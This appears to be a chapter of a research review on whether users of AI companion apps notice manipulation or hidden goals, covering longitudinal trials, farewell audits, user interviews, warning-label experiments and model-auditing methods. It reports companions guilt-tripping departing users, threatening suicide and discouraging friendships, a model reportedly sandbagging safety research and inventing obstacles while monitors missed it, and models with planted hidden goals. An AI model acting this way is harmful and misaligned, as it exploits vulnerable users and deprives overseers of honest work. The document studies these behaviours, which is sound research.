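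Most participants didn't become attached enough to Replika to keep using it. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people from the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey had used it again, while 40 of 65 in the word-game group had kept playing word games. People who seek out Replika themselves may find it harder to stop than those assigned to it by researchers.

Earlier studies disagree about whether attachment grows. In a study by Croes and Antheunis (2021), described by Guingrich and Graziano, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. They liked it less and told it less about themselves as time went on. Marita Skjuve and her colleagues followed 28 new Replika users for 12 weeks and found that relationships formed gradually. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week study by Chandra, Hernandez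 and colleagues, found that people who used chatbots for emotional support became more attached to them but not more dependent. Mitsuku was much less capable than recent language models, and the Replika users had chosen their companion, so the results may be less contradictory than they look.

### Trust and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or with one of two voices, on topics that were personal, impersonal or their own choice. Those who trusted it more at the end were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for how dependent they had been near the start. They also showed slightly more problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes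 with the rest of life.

Fang and colleagues measured trust only once, at the end, so they can't tell whether it had risen or fallen, or whether it came before dependence. Trust may lead people to depend on a chatbot, or people who depend on it may need to believe that it deserves their trust. Perhaps some people become attached to whatever they talk to. Average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

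Participants who thought that ChatGPT recognised their distress and expressed concern socialised slightly more with other people by the end of the study, while those who thought that it shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it. This may hint that it is safer to see a chatbot as attentive than as sharing one's emotions, but the associations were weak, and the researchers regard them as ideas to test in later experiments.

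Fang and colleagues first reported that the voices and topics affected people's loneliness and dependence, but in a later version of the paper they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, whichever version of it they were given. Because nobody assigned them to use it more, their heavy use may have been as much a symptom of these problems as a cause.

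### A year of companionship

Panel studies survey the same people repeatedly in their ordinary lives. They can last longer than trials, but researchers can't control which chatbot people use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. They surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*).

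Folk and Dunn found that when people turned to chatbots for company more often, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not clearly make them feel less connected. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. If the first result holds, a companion chatbot could slowly increase the need for company that keeps its user coming back, which would make it harder for the user to risk the relationship by testing whether its care is genuine.

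Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and invited them back after about a year. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who had continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them a year later.

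Attachment may have deepened over time for many of those 331 people, as this suggests, but the comparison leaves out the other 851 of the original 1,182, including everyone known to have given up.

### How dropout makes long-term users look more trusting

A survey that compares new and long-term users of a companion app can show trust rising with experience even if no one has come to trust the app more, because sceptical users may be more likely to leave. For example, if half of 100 new users rate their trust at 70 out of 100 and half at 40, the average is 55. If 40 of the sceptics and 10 of the trusting users cancel over the next year and nobody changes their rating, the 50 who remain have an average trust of 64, nine points higher.

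The illusion can even hide a decline in trust. If each of those 50 people had lost five points of trust during the year, their average would be 59, still four points above the newcomers' average. Long-term users would look more trusting than beginners even though each of them had become less trusting.

Surveys that question people only once are the most prone to this error. In *CompanionSim*, frequent AI users trusted companion chatbots considerably more than infrequent users did. Frequent use may build trust, but people who distrust AI also have little reason to use it often.

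Following the same people over time removes part of the error, since researchers can compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones. It doesn't help with those who leave before the second survey. If people tend to quit soon after they begin to doubt a companion, their last recorded answer may still express trust.

In the Character.AI study, the share of the original sample that had stopped using chatbots could be anywhere from 9%, if all 743 people who didn't return were still using them, to 72%, if none were. About 60% of the original sample had left the website through which the researchers recruited them, so losing interest in chatbots was not the main reason people didn't return.

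Intensive users were more likely to be using chatbots a year later but less likely to answer the second survey, so the people who returned weren't simply the most devoted users. To correct for dropout, Zhang and colleagues estimated from the first survey how likely each person was to return. This statistical correction can adjust for differences that the first survey recorded, such as age or intensity of use, but not for a suspicion that someone formed six months later.

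A user may cancel because she has found a partner, run short of money or grown bored, so cancelling doesn't prove that she noticed anything false in the AI's care. An exit survey would have to separate users who stopped enjoying the AI from those who stopped believing its care was genuine.

Dropout was a much smaller problem for Kirk and colleagues. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final day, and dropout did not differ noticeably between versions of the model. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain why the warm models' lead shrank. But the researchers paid people to keep talking, and a person who found a cold model dull on the first day would normally have closed the app and never learned to like it. So the trial shows how feelings change in people who stay, including many who would have left if they had not been paid.

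### What these studies rarely measure

*A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (2026), by Yulu Pi and Rosco Hunter, compares 17 studies that followed people over time. Most used the term "longitudinal", but none defined it, and few tracked changes during the study rather than just comparing surveys from the start and end. Such a comparison would have missed the dip that Hwang and colleagues found in the second week and the late rise in sadness in Kirk's trial.

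Pi and Hunter also found little research on children, older adults or people with mental illness, or on whether companions add to human relationships or replace them. There is also little research on how months of excessive agreement affect people's beliefs. This matters because a companion that almost always agrees gives its user few disagreements from which to judge its motives. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to study people's use of AI over time, mentions a three-week experiment on continued flattery, but notes that controlled studies typically last only weeks.

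Participants in the trials described here answered questions about whether they liked an AI, missed it or felt understood by it. The published results don't include what participants thought the AI was trying to achieve. Some interviews with users of AI companions come closer to covering this, but interviews can't show how common an answer is.

That question would be easy to add to the next large trial, and the answers would be useful even if no model had a hidden goal. In that case, any participant who concluded that the researchers had told the model to exploit them would be wrong, so the researchers could see whether such false alarms become more or less common over a month of conversation.

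## What users of companion apps and other deployed systems notice

People who use companion apps are exposed to whatever goals the products actually serve, sometimes for years, and no researcher has told them what to look for. Their accounts are the closest match to the situation of the woman who writes to her companion every night. But nobody can check most of what they say against a known answer, so the most useful evidence comes from moments when a companion visibly does something that helps its maker and harms the user.

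### Clinging at the end of a conversation

When a user says goodbye to a chatbot, she wants to stop, but a company that sells advertisements or subscriptions usually gains if she continues. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first looked at whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since they could just close the app. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share passed 50% among some of the longest.

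The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. For each app, they had a language model play the user in 200 conversations, exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies to the goodbyes. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative. The companion might say that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, act hurt, or ignore the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion owned by a public benefit corporation, which commits to a social purpose as well as profit. None of its 200 replies was manipulative.

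Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. Its contrast with the other apps is also consistent with commercial pressure causing the possessive replies, but the apps differ in other ways. Character.AI and PolyBuzz offer millions of characters, many of them written by users, and a possessive reply may come from a character that somebody wrote to be possessive. The replies appeared after only four exchanges, so the companions had not learned the tactic from a long history with a particular user.

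Saying goodbye is an easy test that users can repeat often. If each goodbye carried the app's average risk of a manipulative reply, ten goodbyes would almost always produce at least one such reply on PolyBuzz, while a Chai user would have about a 23% chance of seeing none. This assumes that the goodbyes are independent, which fits an audit that started a new conversation every time better than it fits one long relationship. A company that reads the study can also remove the clumsiest replies without giving up the aim behind them.

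### When people notice the tactic

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then send it a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five replies modelled on those from the apps, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to stop using it.

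| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 70 |

Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Hints that the app had something more to tell them kept them there by making them curious. Anger also made people write more, but it did not keep them much longer, because they tended to object and leave. One person replied to the arm-grabbing message with "Are you threatening me?" In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person answered politely in 43% and repeated that they wanted to leave in about three-quarters. A company that measured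 success by the number of messages would count both insults and polite replies as successes, and a model trained on that measure would learn to provoke both.

Participants rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, and those who saw more manipulation were more inclined to quit. But the reply that hinted at one more thing, which kept people longest, did not raise the average wish to quit. Karpas (2026) reports in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that De Freitas thinks people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. But the ratings suggest that many people noticed a ploy and didn't much mind it. Friends use the same ploy when they say "one more thing" at the door, usually without harm.

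Noticing manipulation does seem to offer some protection. De Freitas (2026), presenting a later version of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay engaged out of curiosity, and calls this a cognitive defence. This is plausible, but some of the effect could run the other way, since people who aren't curious about what a chatbot will say next may find it easier to recognise the manipulation.

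A third experiment compared people who had chatted for 5 minutes with people who had chatted for 15, and the hint worked equally well on both, so the tactic works even when there is hardly any relationship. Nobody has tested it on people who have used a companion for ten months. By then the woman would have heard the hint often enough to see a pattern, but she might also have come to see it as one of her companion's endearing habits.

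One participant in the Jessie experiment posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit, and other participants joined in. They called the chatbot clingy, whiny and possessive, and one compared it to a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide. None of them had talked to Jessie for more than half an hour. That made the manipulation easier for them to notice than for most users, because sudden neediness is odd in a stranger but may seem natural in a companion that has professed love for months.

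### Remembered birthdays and jealous messages

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romances with AI companions for between one month and two years. Thirteen also shared extracts they had chosen from their chats.

Many of the moments these users took as proof of affection involved memory. One woman felt that her companion genuinely cared because he would suddenly bring up small things she had told him days or weeks earlier. Another's companion remembered her birthday and their anniversary. A third said that the more her companion learned about her, the more endearing she found it, until it became "more than a tool". But any company would want its companion to remember such things, whatever the company's aims, so a remembered birthday is very weak evidence of genuine care (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

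Users mostly felt coerced when they wanted something that didn't involve the companion. One woman said she was going to a party, and her companion told her to change her dress because it would attract attention. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened suicide. Another woman visited her boyfriend in a different city, and her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better.

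Research on couples would predict this. The pleasant moments suited both user and company, but their interests conflicted over the party, the boyfriend and the student's recovery, so those were the moments users could learn from, and some did. The woman whose companion threatened suicide is now afraid to try another AI relationship. The woman with the boyfriend recognised her companion's jealousy and disliked it, but she adapted by calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend", because the companion took that better. She was still in the relationship when Chen and Hiniker spoke to her.

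Other replies were ambiguous. When one user told her companion that she would like to go out and meet people, it agreed that she should, and added that until then she would always have it. A kind friend might say that, but so might a system that had learned to sound supportive while reminding her that she didn't need to go.

The woman whose companion remembered small things also described the clearest hint of a commercial motive. When they argued, he would block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay. She had noticed all of this and still thought that he "probably really did love me".

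Her observation is some evidence, but weaker than it first appears. A model trained on many love stories might pick quarrels for reasons unrelated to revenue, and any long conversation uses up free messages. The evidence would be much stronger if the quarrels tended to start when she was close to her limit. She could check that in her own chat history, and several users of the same app could check it faster.

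Chen and Hiniker conclude that the companions' designs hold on to users through what they call relationship-based deceptive patterns, which exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship. Their chat extracts are good evidence of what the companions wrote but weaker evidence of why, because the participants used more than a dozen products, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a user created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book.

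### Claims that a user can check

Companions also claim to remember users, to understand them, and to have been changed by the relationship. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, checked such claims against both the users' opinions and the system's records. They built a companion called Lita and ran it for about a month on the office messaging system of nine colleagues. Lita was meant to store facts about each person, learn their habits, and keep a first-person account of how it was changing.

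Only the store of facts worked as intended. The other two were supposed to strengthen an observation whenever a similar one came in, which the program judged by counting shared words. It separated words at spaces, which the Japanese entries did not contain, so it never found a match. Whenever the store of habits filled up, the program deleted the oldest entries, and by the end it had discarded 73.6% of what it had recorded. It kept 12 of 61 observations for the colleague who talked to Lita most and 10 of 15 for the one who talked to her least.

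None of this showed in the conversations. Expressed on a scale from 0 to 100, the colleagues' ratings of Lita were 67 for remembering earlier talks, which it did, and 50 for understanding their interests, although most of the material it needed for that was gone. They were more sceptical about the relationship. The statement "Felt that Lita understood me" scored 24, and only one of the nine agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations.

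Ikeda and Ishikawa think that users can check a companion's claims when the evidence lies in its behaviour or in themselves, but not when it lies in the system's internal workings. Users notice when a companion remembers something, but they can't notice the hundreds of observations it discards. On their reading, users who saw Lita remember things also credited it with abilities it did not have. The questionnaire was anonymous, so Ikeda and Ishikawa couldn't compare a person's ratings with that person's records. Six of the nine users described Lita as someone they didn't really know yet, so their scepticism may reflect a short acquaintance more than good judgement.

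Lita had a bug and no hidden goal. But a learned goal, like the bug, would be in the system's internal workings, and if warm recollections can lead users to believe that a companion understands them, they may also lead users to believe that it has good intentions.

Users whose work produces results they can test are in a better position to judge. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research, while its automated monitors mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when it framed the work as improving AI's capabilities. The staff were experts who could see that a solution had worked before the model dropped it, but even they did not find the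 exact cause. When a companion advises the woman to stay at home, she has no such result to check the advice against.

### Whom users blame

Chen and Hiniker asked participants whether they had anything to say to the company behind their companion, but give no count of whom the participants blamed. The participants they quote blamed different things. A woman whose companion turned every subject to sex complained about the underlying model, but she also argued with the companion, which told her that sexuality was part of its nature. The woman who kept reaching the paywall linked her quarrels to the way the app charged. Nobody quoted said outright that the trouble was their own fault, but several acted as though it was their responsibility to fix.

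One of these was a woman whose companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him. She repeatedly swore that she did, but could not convince him. She told the interviewers that his unprompted messages might partly be "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". Then she reasoned that he lived only through their conversations, and so might need company more than she did. After more than a year, she could state the commercial explanation clearly but preferred another.

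In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 34 people aged 18 to 29 compare manipulative and neutral replies in 11 sample conversations, and found a similar spread of blame. Some participants held the company and its developers responsible, others blamed the model or the user, and many thought that several shared the responsibility or that it was unclear who was responsible. Participants readily spotted replies that broke a strong social rule or seemed to promote a brand, but they often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour, even with a neutral reply for comparison. A few recognised a manipulative reply and preferred it anyway because they found it comforting or fun.

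Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) heard more self-blame when they interviewed 30 people for *The AI Amplifier Effect*. The participants, recruited mainly through a Chinese social network, had been in romances with AI for between one month and almost five years. One man said that when he mentioned going out with female friends, his companion went quiet and said she hoped he wouldn't forget about her. He said he felt as though he were betraying her.

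These users also worked hard to explain away faults. One blamed a companion's failing memory on "having a bad day", and another invented a car crash and amnesia to avoid admitting that the system had run out of room for their history. Such faults are poor evidence of motive, but the habit of excusing them could matter more, because users could excuse self-serving acts in the same way.

Pang and colleagues compare this to the way players agree to believe in a game. One participant described "constantly choosing to look past the glitches to protect the relationship". People who talk like this have noticed a lot, so a user who expresses no suspicion in an interview may never have had any, or may have decided earlier not to pursue it.

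Some users asked for better evidence of care. One woman scolded her companion for making promises he couldn't keep and told him not to try to please her without doing anything. Another told hers that if she were hurt, he could only answer in text. Both had seen that their companions could say caring things without giving anything up. The second woman still came to describe her bond with her companion as a "spiritual symbiosis", a phrase he also used.

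### When the company shows through

Companies sometimes make changes that no user can overlook, and the best-known case is Luka's removal of sexual role-play from Replika in February 2023. Pang and colleagues write that moderators of the main Replika forum pinned suicide hotline numbers, that users described grief like that of losing a human partner, and that the protests helped bring the feature back for existing users.

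Grief is consistent with a belief that someone had taken a real companion away, but it doesn't prove that users believed this. Most victims of romance fraud also mourn the relationship more than the money, even when they know it was false. Pang's participants expressed more clearly how they saw such changes. When a platform removed voice messages, one woman felt as if her companion "had his vocal cords cut". Another, after an update changed her companion's tone, felt that "my lover had been replaced by a customer service representative wearing his face". A third compared the content filter to a chaperone kicking down the bedroom door. In each account, the company is an intruder, and the companion is either its victim or gone.

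These users credited the companion with the warmth and blamed the company for the coldness, although the company had produced both. Separating the companion from the company makes some sense, since a model can be better disposed towards users than the company that runs it, as Oakwood's carers were, and a filter is plainly the company's doing. But anyone who sorts the evidence this way will never find anything that counts against the companion, because they will attribute every unwelcome act to someone else. The most devoted of these users, who called the platform an "invisible hand", had told her companion that she was afraid of losing him. He assured her there could never be a bad ending between them. That reassurance came from a product of the company she feared, and it gave her another reason to stay.

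One of the 30 did not make this separation. She compared her companion to a paid host in a bar and was sure his feelings weren't genuine. She had been using AI companions for a year and a half. Knowing it was a business had not put her off, because she wasn't looking for sincerity.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o affected many more people in a similar way. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying customers after users protested, and withdrew it again in February 2026. Pang and colleagues estimate that millions of people called for its return. A few months before the first withdrawal, OpenAI had reversed an update to the same model because it flattered people, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. This was an unusually direct admission of how training can produce agreeable behaviour. The protesters still wanted GPT-4o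 back, though many may never have heard of the admission, and others may have missed the model's writing or familiar manner rather than thinking it cared.

Character.AI's users have also had to think about the company's creditors. Futurism reported that the company, once valued at more than a billion dollars, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. According to TechSpot, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million. A court still has to approve the sale. The company says that the service will continue and that users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

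A Character.AI user might have judged the old company's intentions correctly and now face a new owner with different intentions, who will hold everything she confided. Her favourite character may sound the same the day after the sale. In the Replika episode, by contrast, the companion changed while the owner stayed the same. Users notice a change in a companion's manner at once, but they learn of a change of owner only from the news or an email they may not read. It is too soon for any research on how Character.AI's users have responded to the sale.

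### Who is missing

All this evidence overrepresents people who stayed in their AI relationships and who like to talk about them. Pang and colleagues contacted more than 200 people to recruit 30 participants, and accepted only those with a continuing AI relationship and at least ten posts or comments about it on the social network. This excluded anyone who had realized their companion's care wasn't genuine and left.

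Chen and Hiniker included six people whose relationships had ended. Four of those relationships had lasted no more than three months, while all ten of the continuing ones had lasted longer. This difference doesn't establish that perceptive users leave early, because early exits, like dropout from panel studies, can have different causes. One of the four deleted her app because her exam was over and she no longer needed the support, and the companion's farewell almost changed her mind.

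Forums contain far more people. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and extracted 8,207 descriptions of an exchange between a person and a companion. They found that people who wrote about an AI "soulmate" described emotional support but also manipulation and distress. A member of one of these communities, MyBoyfriendIsAI, felt anxious whenever away from an AI boyfriend, and then felt bad while chatting "because they're fake". Posts like this show that some users miss a companion even though they think it is fake. They can't show how many users feel this way, since most never post. Agarwal and colleagues also took only popular posts from the largest community, so a doubt that nobody else shared was unlikely to be included.

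Audits avoid this problem because a simulated user doesn't become attached to the app, even after 1,200 goodbyes. They can measure how often an app tries to keep users from leaving, and could be extended to cover undisclosed advertising or how apps reply when users mention seeing friends. But the simulated relationship in De Freitas's audit lasted only four exchanges and involved no real user, so it can't show whether people would notice this behavior over time.

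The interviews included no children and few older people. They also missed users who are being exploited without knowing it, since those users could hardly volunteer for a study of exploitation. Their chat histories might provide evidence if they agreed to share them for some other reason. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants offered a complete history instead of selected extracts. With enough complete histories, researchers could find each message that served the company at the user's expense and read how the user replied at the time, before anyone had asked whether the companion's care was real.

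## Experiments on warnings, labels and disclosures

If people seldom notice an AI system's hidden goal by themselves, a warning might help them recognise that the system is steering them, or help them resist the steering. Experiments suggest that a warning can do either without the other. Warnings also make recognition harder to measure, because a user who says that a chatbot was biased may only be repeating the warning.

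### Labelling manipulation as it happens

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative replies during the conversation. They had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window and the rest used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. Anyone who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

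Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot that tried to raise their rating. Ratings rose by an average of 15.3 points among people without DISARM and 3.3 points among people with it, or 78% less. The DISARM group also trusted the chatbot's good intentions less, at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.0 for the others. People without DISARM still leaned towards thinking that the chatbot meant well after sending at least seven messages to it, even though it was working against them.

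Some of the 78% may reflect what participants thought the researchers expected, since labelling a chatbot manipulative implies that a sensible person would not be persuaded by it. Every participant talked to a harmful chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people with DISARM were judging better or would have rejected an honest adviser just as firmly if the interface had wrongly labelled its replies.

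The labels were most useful when the manipulation was subtle. Volunteers in the pilot study often recognised a blatantly manipulative version of the chatbot without help, so they had little reason to open the explanations.

Even when they could see the labels, people rarely questioned the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues sorted the DISARM group's 1,927 messages and found no resistance in about 40% of them. Another 28% disputed the substance of the advice, and fewer than 5% questioned the chatbot's motives or accused it of manipulation. People who more often went along with the chatbot moved further towards its goal, while those who argued or expressed doubt moved less. Questioning its motives was not clearly linked to which way people moved. These results don't show that arguing protects people, because people who are hard to persuade probably argue more.

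### A warning that changed choices but not awareness

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat window and barks when a separate model detects manipulation. In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot had instructions to use one of five techniques: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in a subject the user hadn't raised, or giving careless advice. After each of these ten replies, participants chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

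Each of the five groups had 30 people.

| What participants received | Manipulative replies they flagged | Steered suggestions they followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the five techniques beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| The briefing and a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| A warning when the dog detected manipulation | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| The same warning, with a compulsory written answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

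Overall, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative replies. The plain warning was the only intervention that clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot, but it didn't make them flag more replies or report more manipulation afterwards. In one choice, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour. Half of the people who got no help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the plain warning.

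The groups were too small to rank the interventions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the compulsory answer to protect people best, but the results don't show that it worked better or worse than the plain warning.

People probably noticed more manipulative replies than they flagged. Flagging was voluntary, and someone who had just watched a dog bark at a message had little reason to flag it too. But the group without help had no barking dog and still flagged only 3.7% of the manipulative replies.

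Across all the groups, people flagged 4% of the flattering replies and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with them, the highest rate for any technique. They flagged careless advice and slipped-in subjects even less often, at 2% each. They flagged claims of human experience most often, at 14%, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. The 77% doesn't show how much the flattery influenced people, because the suggestions may have been good ones and nobody received the same suggestions without the compliments.

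The dog barked an average of about 13 times for each person in the plain-warning group, and about four of those barks were mistakes that came after replies in which the chatbot had no instruction to manipulate. Participants also made choices after some of these ordinary replies, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report whether the warnings made people reject more of the good suggestions. The drop from 71.7% to 53.7% could therefore reflect better judgement or more caution about everything the chatbot said.

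### Recognition as a measure of safety

A company that judged warnings by how many users recognised manipulation would have discarded the most effective one in the AI Watchdog experiment, and could also have kept one that did little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it slightly less objective than people who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they had been right and no more willing to make amends.

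The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests, because the banner's effects on trust and objectivity were small and the experiment can't rule out an effect of similar size on how right people felt. The most relevant result for AI companions may be that the banner did not reduce people's sense that the chatbot understood and cared for them, even though they had read that it would validate them regardless.

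Resistance is the better measure of whether a user is safe from a particular piece of advice. But a user who turns down one suggestion without knowing why will have to resist the next one too. Recognizing the goal an AI companion's advice serves lets the user decide whether to keep the companion at all. A trial of warnings should measure both whether users resist the advice and whether they recognize its goal.

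### Saying that it is an AI and saying what it wants

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this kind of label on 1,500 British adults (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a government policy, and all of them knew that it represented a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same notice and a statement that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to admit it. This group could also read those instructions.

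Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by 6.3 points with the statement of purpose. The AI label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. People who read the statement of purpose were more aware afterwards that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, and they argued more in their heads against what the chatbot said.

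About half of the persuasive effect remained even though people could read the chatbot's instructions. It may have been reasonable for them to be persuaded, because the chatbot relied on facts and evidence, and someone with a stake in the outcome can still make a good argument.

A warning may not need to identify a chatbot's goal to reduce its influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Some participants read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue. The warnings cut the chatbot's influence on their political views by about half. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the chatbot would argue for, which made no detectable difference.

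This is encouraging for users of AI companions, because perhaps nobody outside a company knows exactly what its model has learned to pursue. But a general warning applies equally to a caring companion and an exploitative one, so it can make a user more careful without helping her tell which kind she has. Neither of these political studies included an honest chatbot.

Political persuasion may also be easier to resist than a companion's affection. The chatbots in Orchinik and Rand's experiments mostly argued against what people already thought, so a warning gave people a reason to keep their opinions. The flattering chatbot in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues took the users' side, so resisting it would have required users to argue against themselves. Knowing about a commercial purpose doesn't always help people resist persuasion, since the "Sponsored" labels tested by Salvi and colleagues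 did not significantly reduce it.

Users of companion apps have even less to learn from an AI label than the British participants did. According to *Digital Companionship* (2025), most of the Replika users in the study described emotional connections with the chatbot at least as strong as those with people, while knowing that it was artificial. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that compulsory reminders of this could do harm. They are concerned that reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*), and that people may confide more when they remember that no human is listening (WUWM, 2026). Their paper is an opinion piece, and Michigan State University (2026) notes that they call for research into how reminders affect emotional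 dependence.

### Who could supply the warning

DISARM's labels came from a plan that the manipulative chatbot wrote before each reply, stating which tactic it would use and which goal the tactic would serve. No real product would have such a plan to work from. When Smith and colleagues asked another language model to identify the tactics and goals from the conversation alone, its answers hardly agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. A statement of purpose depends on the company being honest, and even an honest company can't disclose a goal that its model has learned without anyone's knowledge.

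Outside auditors can learn things about a model that its users can't, provided the company gives them access. They can read its hidden instructions and training records, question it thousands of times while posing as different users, and examine its internal activity as it writes a reply. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with planted behaviours, including a secret wish for the user to become attached. The investigator was allowed ten guesses and identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which sent the model many varied prompts. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found the planted goals, one of which was to promote an invented dessert brand, in all six test runs. Unlike an auditor of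 a commercial model, the researchers already knew which conversations would bring out each goal.

Auditors can also find evidence in messages that look harmless. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully, then collected its answers and removed any that seemed suspicious. A second model, not yet trained to act as an assistant, calculated how probable each answer would be if it came from an assistant with that secret wish and if it came from an ordinary one. Given 30 answers from each source, the method could tell which set was which about 94% of the time. Language models that only read the answers did no better than guessing. The method needs a specific suspicion to test. Amram also tried it on a motive that came from an instruction, and a goal learned in training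 might leave different traces.

The investigator in AuditBench could reliably tell, just by chatting with it, which model encouraged users to become attached, because the behaviour showed in ordinary replies. Users have access to the same kind of evidence, but the investigator was looking for a hidden behaviour, could start new conversations freely, and had no relationship to lose.

### Warnings after months of attachment

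All the experiments on warnings described here used a single session with a chatbot that participants had just met. Nobody has tested whether the same warnings would work on someone who has confided in a companion every night for ten months. There are several reasons to expect weaker effects. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that a social and emotional bond may be the strongest obstacle to judging a chatbot's replies dispassionately. Such a person would also have to weigh a stranger's warning against about 300 pleasant conversations. Some victims of romance fraud dismiss warnings even from relatives.

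A user who was warned about her AI companion would probably tell it about the warning. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had no information about which participants had read its instructions, so it couldn't adapt its replies to them. A companion that was told about the warning could respond with reassurance or apparent hurt, depending on what had worked on her before.

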